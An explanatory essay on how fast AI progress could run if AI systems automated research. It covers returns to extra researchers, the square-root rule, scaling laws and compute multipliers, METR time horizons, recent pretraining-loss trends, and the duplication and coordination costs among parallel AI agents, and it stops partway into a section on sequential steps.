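# Returns to compute and to additional AI researchers during a rapid AI takeoff

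## Compute, researchers and three kinds of diminishing returns

Artificial intelligence (AI) improves mainly because companies train their models with more computing power, or "compute", and because their researchers find methods that get better results from the same amount of it. Until recently people did nearly all of that research, but AI systems now do a growing part of it. A company can run as many copies of an AI system as its chips allow, so forecasters try to estimate how fast progress would be if the researchers were software. A takeoff is the period in which AI systems go from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. It could take the form of a software intelligence explosion, in which better algorithms alone accelerate progress while the stock of compute stays the same.

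Forecasts of a takeoff's speed depend on how a model's performance rises with compute and how the pace of progress rises with the number of researchers. If an AI company with 1,000 researchers gained 100,000 AI researchers overnight, each as capable as one of its current researchers, the relation between researchers and pace would determine how much faster the company improved its models.

A hundredfold increase in research labour is not extreme by the standards of this field. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* includes a guess that when AI can first do all of AI research, a company could run the equivalent of 20,000 copies at once, each working at 50 times human speed. Together they would do the work of a million human research scientists.

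A factory with a hundred times the workers, machines and floor space would produce at least a hundred times the goods, but a hundred times the inputs to research may not produce a hundred times the progress. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that two teams may duplicate each other's work, and a second copy of a discovery is worth almost nothing. Interviews with AI researchers in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* led to an estimate that progress with abundant AI labour would be 2 to 20 times as fast as it is now, with compute for experiments as the likely bottleneck. Under a common rule of thumb, the pace of progress is proportional to the square root of the number of researchers, so a hundred times the researchers would make progress ten times as fast, which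 is within that range.

### What goes into AI progress

AI companies use compute in three ways, and lumping them together causes much confusion. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Experiment compute is used for research runs, such as testing a new design on a small model. Inference compute is used to run models after training, including copies that work as researchers. The remaining input is research labour, human or artificial.

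Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs only about 10%. They found no public data on what companies spend on inference for research, though OpenAI stated in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown a hundredfold in six months. Staff and chips have also grown together, with staff at the leading companies multiplying by two or three each year and the world's stock of AI chips by about 3.3. No one has yet observed a company's research staff growing a hundredfold while its stock of chips stayed the same.

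Researchers' output is harder to count than chips. Economists of AI usually measure it as algorithmic efficiency, written A, which doubles when the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halves. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The training compute needed to match its accuracy at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so A doubled about every nine months. They also collect estimates based on other measures, in which A grows by a factor of about 3 a year for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, and by a factor of either 3.5 or 10 a year for the whole training process.

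Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A company that trains on four times the chips with methods three times as efficient has twelve times the effective compute. This definition treats a better algorithm as equally valuable at every scale. But one study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that pretraining efficiency grew by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models and only 1.5 a year for small ones.

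Some authors also use A for the efficiency of running a model rather than training it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) begins with a case in which every software improvement reduces the compute needed to run a system of a given ability. The distinction matters for takeoff because a company can run more AI researchers on the same chips when each one needs less compute, whereas more efficient training does not directly increase that number.

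### Power laws and elasticities

In a power law, one quantity varies with another raised to a fixed exponent, Y = X^a. With an exponent of 1, doubling X doubles Y. With an exponent of 0.5, doubling X multiplies Y by about 1.41, and doubling Y takes four times as much X. These ratios hold at any scale, so Y doubles whether X goes from 1 to 4 or from 1,000 to 4,000. But when the exponent is below 1, each additional unit of X adds less to Y than the one before. If progress follows the square root of headcount, the first researcher adds 1 unit of progress and the 101st adds about 0.05.

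The exponent on an input in a power law is its elasticity, the percentage change in output from a 1% increase in that input while the other inputs stay fixed. An elasticity of 0.5 for researchers means that 1% more researchers produce 0.5% more progress. Elasticities are constant in a power law, which makes power laws easy to work with, but elasticities can vary in general, so it is risky to extend a power law far beyond the data.

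### The equation of idea production

The equation behind most takeoff models comes from the study of whole economies. In the growth models of the early 1990s, the growth rate of knowledge rose with the number of researchers, so an expanding research workforce should have brought ever faster growth. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialised countries contradicts this prediction, and proposed a modified model. Applied to AI, its central equation is:

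dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

- dA/dt is the pace of progress: how much algorithmic efficiency rises per unit of time.
- R is research effort at that moment. In the simplest version it is the number of researchers.
- δ is a constant for the basic productivity of research.
- λ, the parallel-work exponent, is the elasticity of the pace of progress to research effort applied at the same time. Below 1, doubling the effort less than doubles the pace.
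- β, the difficulty exponent, sets how quickly further proportional improvements get harder to find as A rises.

Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, call the loss from a λ below 1 the "stepping on toes effect", in which researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work, by accident or because they are racing for the same patent. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the force behind β the "fishing-out effect". The image goes back at least to Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, who compares knowledge to a pond stocked with 100 fish, each harder to catch than the one before. Past discoveries also make today's researchers more productive, which counteracts the fishing-out effect. Jones's exponent on A, φ = 1−β, captures the net effect of the two.

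Dividing both sides by A makes the role of β easier to see. The left side becomes the growth rate of efficiency, and the right side becomes δ · R^λ · A^(−β), the form in Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* If β is 0, a constant research staff keeps efficiency growing at a constant percentage rate. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate the same staff can achieve. If β is 0.5, each doubling cuts that rate to about 71% of its previous value.

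Multiplying the number of researchers by 100 multiplies research effort, R, by 100 only if labour is the sole input or the other inputs grow in proportion. Cunningham and colleagues instead model R as a function of human researchers, inference compute and experiment compute. How far extra labour can then make up for scarce compute depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. When σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits output. Two forecasters who agree on how many researchers a company will have can therefore still disagree about λ, because one includes the shortage of experiment compute in the parallel-work discount and the other models it separately.

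### The square-root rule

The square-root rule is this equation with λ set to 0.5. Four times the research effort gives twice the pace, and a hundred times gives ten times. Working backwards, a company that wanted progress a hundred times as fast would need ten thousand times the researchers. For increases as large as the one in the opening case, the answer is very sensitive to the exponent:

| Research effort multiplied by | Pace if λ = 1 | Pace if λ = 0.7 | Pace if λ = 0.5 | Pace if λ = 0.3 |
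|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.6 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 3.2 | 2 |
| 100 | 100 | 25 | 10 | 4 |

The λ of one half is an assumption that forecasters make, not a measured law, and the theory doesn't single it out. Jones says only that duplication suggests a λ below 1, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) allows any value above 0 and up to 1. λ might even exceed 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* works through an estimate of 1.40, at which doubling the researchers would more than double the pace. Trammell objects to using a constant λ at all, because any constant value above 0 implies that a company could make progress as fast as it liked by adding enough researchers, which he finds implausible.

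### Three diminishing returns

The square-root rule describes diminishing returns to parallel work, that is, to adding researchers who work at the same time. People often confuse these with diminishing returns to training compute, or with the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In all three cases a large increase in an input brings a smaller increase in a result, but the inputs and results differ.

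Diminishing returns to training compute concern a single model. When a company keeps its methods the same and trains with more compute, each added operation improves performance by less. This relation is described by a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error or performance from compute, model size or data. It does not include the number of researchers. Cunningham and colleagues fit a simple scaling law to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. Their slope implies that ten times the training compute adds about 15 points, roughly the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. A gain of 30 points would take a hundred times the compute.

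The discount for parallel work concerns how much more a large staff finds out in a week than a small staff that starts with the same knowledge. It applies as soon as the company gains its AI researchers, and it would apply even if the supply of good ideas were endless.

Rising difficulty, by contrast, takes hold as research succeeds. Researchers tend to pick the low-hanging fruit first, the improvements that are easy to find for someone of a given ability, and what remains takes more effort. Suppose β is 1, and the company's original 1,000 researchers would need a year to double algorithmic efficiency. The same staff would then need two years for the next doubling and four for the one after. With a hundred times the researchers and the square-root rule, everything goes ten times as fast: about five weeks for the first doubling, ten for the second and 21 for the third. After a year efficiency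 stands at 11 times its starting level, where the original staff would have reached 2 times. Yet by then the enlarged staff is improving efficiency at a rate of about 91% a year, slightly below the 100% a year at which the small staff began. The tenfold advantage in pace over the small staff was real, but the growth rate has fallen back to where it started. (The calculation keeps the number of researchers constant. If better algorithms also allowed the company to run more of them, the growth rate would fall more slowly, or might even rise.)

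Mixing up these effects leads to wrong forecasts. If a doubling of efficiency is worth as much as a doubling of compute, each adds about 4.5 points to the capabilities index. At the tenfold pace from the square-root rule, efficiency doublings arrive ten times as often, so the index rises ten times as fast for as long as that pace lasts. Discounting this pace again for diminishing returns to compute would count them twice, because the 4.5 points per doubling already reflect those returns.

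Parallel work and rising difficulty are harder to tell apart in practice, because AI companies were hiring while they used up the easier ideas. When efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, their history determines only the ratio λ/β. This ratio, the returns to research effort r, equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If both have tripled every year, r is 1, which fits λ = β = 1 and λ = β = 0.5 equally well. But if a company's research effort grew a hundredfold overnight, progress would be a hundred times as fast under the first pair of values and only ten times as fast under the second.

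Trammell suggests an experiment that could separate the two. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and measure how much progress each group makes in a fixed period. Every group would start with the same knowledge, so the comparison would show the group size at which additional agents start mostly repeating one another's work.

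## How performance depends on training compute

AI companies routinely run an experiment similar to the one Trammell suggests, but they vary training compute instead of research staff. They train a series of models by the same method, with more compute each time, and measure how good each one is. For language models, they usually measure the loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates how loss is calculated with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the first three words, and the researcher takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to "chocolate". The average of this number over every token in a test text is the loss, also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity.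 A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69.

No amount of training brings the loss on real text down to zero, because the next word is partly unpredictable. For example, either "chocolate" or "cake" could follow "I really like". Researchers call the loss due to this unpredictability the irreducible loss. The rest is the reducible loss, which more compute can shrink.

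### How a scaling-law experiment works

A model's size, N, is its number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Training a model on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so a company with a fixed budget has to choose between training a larger model on less text and a smaller one on more.

To find the best combination of N and D, researchers train dozens or hundreds of small models with different values of each and record the final losses. They fit a formula to the results and use it to calculate the lowest loss achievable with each compute budget. Then they extend this curve to budgets far larger than any in the experiment. A company can afford very few training runs at the largest scale, so it uses the curve to forecast the loss before paying for one. The forecast holds only if the company keeps its method, its mix of training data and its test text the same.

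### The formulas of 2020 and 2022

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, ran this experiment at OpenAI with models of up to about 1.5 billion parameters. When they chose the best model size for each budget, the loss L followed a power law in training compute C:

L = (C₀/C)^0.050

C₀ is a constant. Increasing compute tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, an 11% reduction. The formula has no term for irreducible loss, so it predicts that the loss approaches zero as compute grows. It therefore can't hold at every scale, and the paper notes that the trend must level off somewhere.

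Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and gave size and data separate terms:

L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

- 1.69 is the estimate of irreducible loss.
- The second term is the loss from having a model of limited size.
- The third is the loss from training it on a limited amount of text.

The formula's exponents on N and D, written here as p and q, also determine how loss depends on compute. When a company splits its compute budget between N and D to minimize loss, the second and third terms stay in a fixed proportion as the budget grows, so N^p rises in proportion to D^q. Since C is proportional to N times D, the best N grows as C^(q/(p+q)), and the reducible loss falls as C^(−pq/(p+q)). With exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, pq/(p+q) is 0.154, so ten times the compute multiplies the reducible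 loss by 0.70.

The 2022 numbers needed correcting. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt*, recovered the data points from one of the paper's charts and found that the published formula fitted them poorly. Its confidence intervals were also implausibly narrow: they would have required more than 600,000 training runs. The original team traced the error to a fitting procedure that had stopped too early. The corrected formula is:

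L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.35 + 2085/D^0.37

| Formula | Exponent on compute | Fall in reducible loss from 10 times the compute | Fall from 100 times the compute | Best model size grows as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues (2020) | 0.050 | 11% (of the whole loss) | 21% | C^0.73 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) | 0.154 | 30% | 51% | C^0.45 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | 0.178 | 34% | 56% | C^0.51 |

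The first row looks much worse than the others mainly because its percentages apply to the whole loss, including the part that no training can remove. To test the 2022 results, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The corrected formula gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.97, of which only 0.16 is reducible. Ten times the compute would remove a third of that 0.16, lowering the whole loss by less than 3%, to 1.92.

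In the corrected formula, the best model size grows roughly with the square root of compute (last column), and the two other methods in the 2022 paper gave nearly the same result. Compute is proportional to the product of model size and data, so a company that increases both by the same factor increases each by the square root of the increase in compute. With a hundred times the compute, it should train a model ten times as large on ten times the text. This rule for dividing a compute budget is unrelated to the square root about researchers, and it doesn't imply anything about how fast a hundred times the researchers would make progress.

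By contrast, the 2020 advice was to use ten times the compute on a model 5.4 times as large, with only 1.9 times the text. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced both results and traced the difference to the 2020 set-up. Kaplan and colleagues had left the model's final layer out of their compute count, and some of their training settings suited small models badly. Such errors change the slope of the fitted curve, and a small error in slope becomes a large error in the prediction at a thousand times the scale.

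### Counting better algorithms as extra compute

Following the 2020 advice wasted compute. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla took about as much compute to train and scored 67.5% on MMLU, a test of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, more than 7 points above Gopher. According to the corrected formula, a training run with the best balance of model size and data would have reached Gopher's loss with about half the compute.

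A compute-equivalent gain, or compute multiplier, is the compute an old method would need to match a new method's result, divided by the compute the new method used. If reducible loss follows the same exponent under both methods, the new method shifts the whole loss curve sideways by a constant distance on a logarithmic compute axis. A single number then describes the gain at every compute budget, so researchers can multiply physical compute by that number to get effective compute.

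But if the new method has a steeper exponent than the old one, the gain is larger for larger training runs. With exponents γ₁ for the old method and γ₂ for the new one, matching the two losses gives:

compute-equivalent gain = constant × C^(γ₂/γ₁ − 1)

If γ₁ is 0.15 and γ₂ is 0.18, the gain grows as C^0.2. A method that halves the compute needed to train a small model would then cut it by a factor of eight for a model trained with a thousand times as much compute.

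Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that the largest advance of the past decade behaved this way. They tried to explain an earlier estimate that training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they removed key innovations from small models, they could account for a factor of less than 10, and other innovations in the literature added less than another factor of 10. They then compared transformers, the design behind today's language models, with LSTMs, an older design, at several scales. The transformers had the steeper exponent. The team's results, extrapolated to the largest models of 2023, accounted for a factor of 6,930, most of it from the switch from LSTMs to transformers. Someone who trained only small models over those years would have seen much less progress.

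Performance at a given amount of compute also depends on the training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined a published training recipe and a public text dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models with up to 10^19 operations, which is very little compute by current standards. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because measuring loss on one fixed text would favour models trained on similar text. Better data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12 times, and better models gave a gain of 3.7 times. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44 times in six years, or 1.9 times a year.

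That is slower than the usual estimate of about 3 times a year for pretraining, as we would expect if gains grow with scale. But scale can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-2 was also a small model, and the compute needed to match it fell 700-fold, or about 2.5 times a year. The two comparisons used different tests and recipes, and a compute-equivalent gain depends on both.

Forecasting a takeoff requires estimating how much scale-dependent methods would improve efficiency if the stock of chips stopped growing. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company discovers a method when its largest runs use 10^22 operations, but measures the gain only after scaling up to 10^25. The gain may look like a factor of 4 when it would have been close to 1 without the extra compute. Forecasters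 who use the larger figure will overestimate r, the returns to research effort, because efficiency growth is the numerator of r.

Davidson expects the error to be small, because AI companies probably compare each new model with one from a few months or a year earlier. In his main example, a company trains one model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the newer model, a 3.3-fold gain. To remove the effect of scale, the company would use the 2026 methods to train a model with only 10^25 operations. That model might match one trained by the 2025 methods with 2.5 × 10^25, a 2.5-fold gain. In terms of growth rates, the correction reduces the numerator of r by about a quarter.

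A quarter is enough to move some estimates of r from above 1 to below it. Davidson's reassurance also depends on a guess about how companies measure their progress, which they could settle by publishing both calculations. It doesn't extend to efficiency estimates that span a decade of growing training runs, like the one that Gundlach and colleagues examined. (Whether a company can discover such methods at all without large experiments is a separate problem, about the supply of compute for research.)

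### From loss to ability

Scaling laws predict a model's loss, which measures how well it guesses the next token. Loss is only loosely related to how well a model does useful work, and a small change in loss can accompany a large change in ability. For example, Chinchilla scored more than 7 points higher than Gopher on MMLU, though its loss was only about 0.03 lower according to the corrected formula.

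A small fall in loss can correspond to a large improvement in ability, partly because the loss is an average over many easy tokens. In a computer program, most tokens are brackets, repeated names and other tokens that any decent model predicts correctly. Suppose that one token in a hundred requires understanding what the program is for, and that a better model raises the probability of the correct token there from 10% to 50%. If the two models do equally well on the other 99 tokens, the average loss falls by only 0.016, but the better model is five times as likely to get the difficult token right, and the program may not work without it.

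Before training a model, researchers can forecast its loss much better than they can forecast what it will be able to do. Nobody has a formula for which abilities appear at which loss. When OpenAI published a chart of its models' losses in November 2026, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky commented that no one had predicted which abilities would fall where on it, as quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

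Loss also leaves out much of modern training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls it an excellent research tool for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. In this second stage a model learns from rewards, for example for solving science problems or writing code that works. (This is Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling law and now Anthropic's chief science officer.)

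The second stage can add a lot of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. These appear to be scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If so, the 22-point difference is equivalent to about 29 times the training compute, based on the slope of 15 points for each tenfold increase.

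In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov (2026) measured the same effect in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Among reasoning models whose base versions had the same loss, scores on the index rose 52% as fast as the best open-weight scores overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). So roughly half the recent progress of these models would have happened without any improvement in pretraining loss. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading companies' closed models.

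Even an extremely capable model can have infinite loss. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that is extremely capable but never produces the letter Z. It gives zero probability to some tokens that occur in ordinary text, so its loss is infinite. Nobody would build this model by accident, but the example shows that comparing models' losses is informative about their abilities only when the models were trained in similar ways.

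### Time horizons

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures ability in a unit that is easier to relate to work. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks that take from seconds to many hours. They run each AI model on the same tasks and fit a curve for how its success rate falls as the human time increases. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though it may need only a few minutes for each.

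Time horizons are sensitive to small improvements in reliability. A model with a 1% chance of a fatal mistake at each step has a 50% chance of finishing a 69-step task. Halving the chance of a mistake to 0.5% raises that length to 138 steps. *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (Ord, 2025) found that a constant chance of failure for each minute of human working time fits METR's original results fairly well. If this is right, a model's horizon doubles each time its failure rate halves, which helps explain how steady gains in accuracy can produce exponential growth in task length.

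From 2019 to 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, November 2026) reports that the doubling time has since fallen to about 3.6 months. Horizons therefore grow about tenfold in a year, up from 3.3-fold under the old trend. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

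Estimates at the long end of the scale are the least certain. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. Even after the revision, the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate. METR also found that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks are in the set. These problems cast more doubt on a single figure, such as 27 hours, than on the direction of the trend.

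Training compute and software both improved while time horizons grew, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models horizons as depending on training compute and algorithms, with progress in algorithms also depending on spending on compute. Horizons and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. Under the model, this implies that the growth rate of horizons is proportional to that of compute, so if compute grew half as fast, horizons would take twice as long to double. Using OpenAI's projections for its own compute, the model predicts that AI would reach a one-month horizon at 80% reliability seven years later than a simple extension of the trend suggests.

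This result depends on the assumption that algorithms improve in step with compute, and that assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion from the start. The recent data give some reason to doubt it, because cutting the doubling time from 7 months to 3.6 would require compute to grow almost twice as fast as before, unless something else had changed.

Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three of four measures of AI capability around the time when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. Companies also began to use more reinforcement learning and more inference compute in the same few months, so the data can't separate these possible causes. Progress didn't accelerate on the fourth measure, in which models get only five attempts at unusual programming problems and no outside tools. The speed-up may be concentrated in the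 kinds of work that companies train for. That matters for forecasters who use time horizons to calibrate models of a takeoff, because AI research includes plenty of work that is hard to check automatically and so harder to train for.

### The fall in pretraining loss since early 2026

Until late 2026, outsiders had little data on whether pretraining itself was still improving at the leading companies. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) then reported the losses of 13 OpenAI base models (models before reinforcement learning) on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the company kept out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%,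 40% and 47% for the correct token.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written by Cotra and Denain (2026) for METR, fits two straight lines to these data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes an unreleased internal model.

Standard scaling laws would have predicted a slowdown. If effective compute grows at a rate g, and γ is the exponent on compute, then:

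yearly fall in loss = γ × g × reducible loss

As the reducible loss shrinks, the same growth rate of effective compute reduces it by less each year. So if the loss starts falling seven times as fast while γ and the irreducible loss stay the same, the growth rate of effective compute must have risen more than sevenfold.

On rough numbers, the slow period seems to need as much explanation as the fast one. No one knows the irreducible loss on OpenAI's code, but suppose it is either 0.5 or 0.65, and that the corrected exponent of 0.178 applies. In the slow period, at a loss of 0.9, a fall of 0.022 a year then corresponds to effective compute growing by a factor of only 1.4 a year if the irreducible loss is 0.5, or 1.6 if it is 0.65. The contributions from chips and algorithms were each roughly tripling every year, which would have allowed much faster growth. In the fast period, at a loss of 0.8,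 a fall of 0.156 a year corresponds to a factor of about 18 if the irreducible loss is 0.5, or about 340 if it is 0.65.

A stall followed by rapid catching up would produce this pattern. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then have fixed its problems, applied the accumulated research and used compute that it hadn't used for earlier models. gw treats this as the default explanation but doesn't claim to have proved it. It fits the arithmetic well, and if it is right, much of the acceleration is a one-time recovery that won't continue at the same rate. AI doing more of the research could also have contributed, because that would push the curve in the same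 direction.

Part of the bend may come from the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that OpenAI did not correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer cuts the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token carries more information, and the loss rises from 0.91 to 0.96 even if the model predicts the code equally well. Without a correction, this would hide more than two years of progress at the earlier rate and make the slow period look slower than it was. Ord also suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. The blog expresses doubt about this, though OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small. A change in the training data could also affect the curve, because more or better code would reduce the loss on OpenAI's programs by more than it improved the model elsewhere.

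None of this directly tests a scaling law, which holds the method fixed. OpenAI's chart plots models by date, and those models differ in compute, algorithms and data. The sharp fall could reflect a large increase in effective compute with unchanged exponents, or new methods with steeper exponents. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would help distinguish these explanations. The record does show that pretraining had not reached its limit at the losses of 2023 to 2025, when little changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

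How much further compute can improve performance depends heavily on the irreducible loss. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70. By the same rough formula, reducing the loss from 0.76 to 0.69 takes about 6 times the effective compute if the irreducible loss is 0.5, and about 290 times if it is 0.65. If it is 0.7, no amount of compute is enough.

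## Why more researchers working at once add less than proportionally

A company can also improve its models by adding researchers, but four effects keep the pace of progress from rising in proportion to their number. Some researchers would repeat each other's work, all of them would spend time coordinating, and many would wait for results they need. If the company hires people, later hires may be less able than earlier ones. All four effects lower λ, the parallel-work exponent, but each follows its own formula, and the last disappears when the researchers are identical copies of one AI system.

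### Duplicated work

How often researchers repeat each other's work by accident depends on how many worthwhile projects there are for each of them. Suppose that N researchers each choose one of M equally good projects at random. A given researcher misses a given project with probability 1 − 1/M, so all N miss it with probability (1 − 1/M)^N. The expected number of projects that at least one researcher chooses is:

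distinct projects = M(1 − (1 − 1/M)^N)

With 100 projects, 10 researchers cover 9.6 of them on average, 100 researchers cover 63.4, and 1,000 cover 99.996. The first tenfold increase in researchers multiplies the number of projects covered by 6.6, and the second by only 1.6.

When M is large, (1 − 1/M)^N is close to e^(−x), where x = N/M is the number of researchers per project. The elasticity of distinct projects to the number of researchers is then about x/(e^x − 1), which falls steadily as x rises:

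| Researchers per project (x) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.26 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local elasticity | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.03 |

In this model, a λ of one half is correct only when there are about five researchers for every four projects. It understates the benefit of adding researchers when there are fewer per project and overstates it when there are more.

Real research can involve more or less duplication than the model predicts. A manager who assigns the projects can avoid duplication completely until every project has a researcher, but people tend to crowd into the projects that look best. M also doesn't stay fixed, because finished projects lead to new ones.

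Identical copies of an AI system should duplicate each other's work more than people do, because copies that start with the same information tend to make the same choice. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents, all running the same model, that began building a game at the same moment. Eighteen of them created a branch of the code with the same name. When Anthropic asked another group of agents to each create something impressive, more than half built one of two kinds of program, even though they could talk to each other. If every copy picks the same project, adding copies does not increase the number of projects covered, and the elasticity is zero.

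This problem is fairly easy to reduce, at least in small groups. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to research how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. When the copies chose their own directions, they soon concentrated on a few, such as having the model train on its own answers. When each copy received a different direction at the start, the group improved faster and ended with a better result. The directions could be vague. According to Anthropic, one suggested using tools for examining a model's internals, and another suggested thinking about reweighting the training data.

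Copies can also look up what the others have done. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), five AI researchers posted every result and its code to a shared forum, so that each could extend the others' work instead of repeating it. But both experiments had fewer than ten researchers, and it is easy to hand out nine different directions. To keep 100,000 copies from duplicating each other's work, a company would need 100,000 directions worth pursuing, and M in the model is the supply of such directions.

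### The cost of coordination

To avoid duplicating each other's work, researchers have to communicate, which also takes time. Brooks's law, a rule from software engineering, holds that adding people to a late project makes it later. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) attributes this to communication overhead that grows with the square of the number of people. Ten people form 45 pairs, 100 form 4,950, and 1,000 form almost 500,000. If each researcher spent half a percent of working time on every colleague, a staff of 100 would do as much work as about 50 people who didn't need to communicate, and a staff of 200 would do only as much as one.

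Large organisations divide people into teams so that most of them deal with only a few others. The same approach works for AI agents. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes how Cursor, a company that makes AI programming tools, first gave its agents equal status and a shared file in which to claim tasks. Only one agent could use the file at a time. Twenty agents slowed to the pace of two or three, and they avoided difficult tasks. Cursor then made some agents planners, which divided up the project, and others workers, which each completed one task without communicating with other workers. After this change, hundreds of agents could help build the same web browser with few conflicts.

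Cursor had to remove other bottlenecks too. Lin reports in *Towards self-driving codebases* that an agent that combined everyone's changes couldn't keep up with hundreds of workers. Requiring every change to be free of errors also slowed the system down, because many agents rushed to fix the same small mistake and got in each other's way. Cursor removed the combining agent and accepted a low, steady rate of errors. Lin found that the final design's output of text grew in proportion to the number of agents. That is encouraging, but progress on the browser may not have grown as fast as the amount of text.

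Even identical copies have trouble coordinating, because each copy works only from the text in its own context. In one Anthropic test, groups of four agents had to choose between two options, and the facts that pointed to the right option were split among the agents. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. After discussion, groups running the most capable model chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running the other models only 17% to 36%.

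The losses from working in parallel do seem to shrink as models improve. Anthropic also had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a game together. With two older models, the share of proposed changes that were merged into the shared code fell steeply as the groups grew. With most newer models the share stayed high, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only one, Claude Sonnet 5, both shared files and got most of its changes accepted.

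### Steps that must happen in sequence

Some work can't start until other work is finished. Yudkowsky (2013) points out in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine. In AI research, the result of one experiment often determines which experiment is worth running next.

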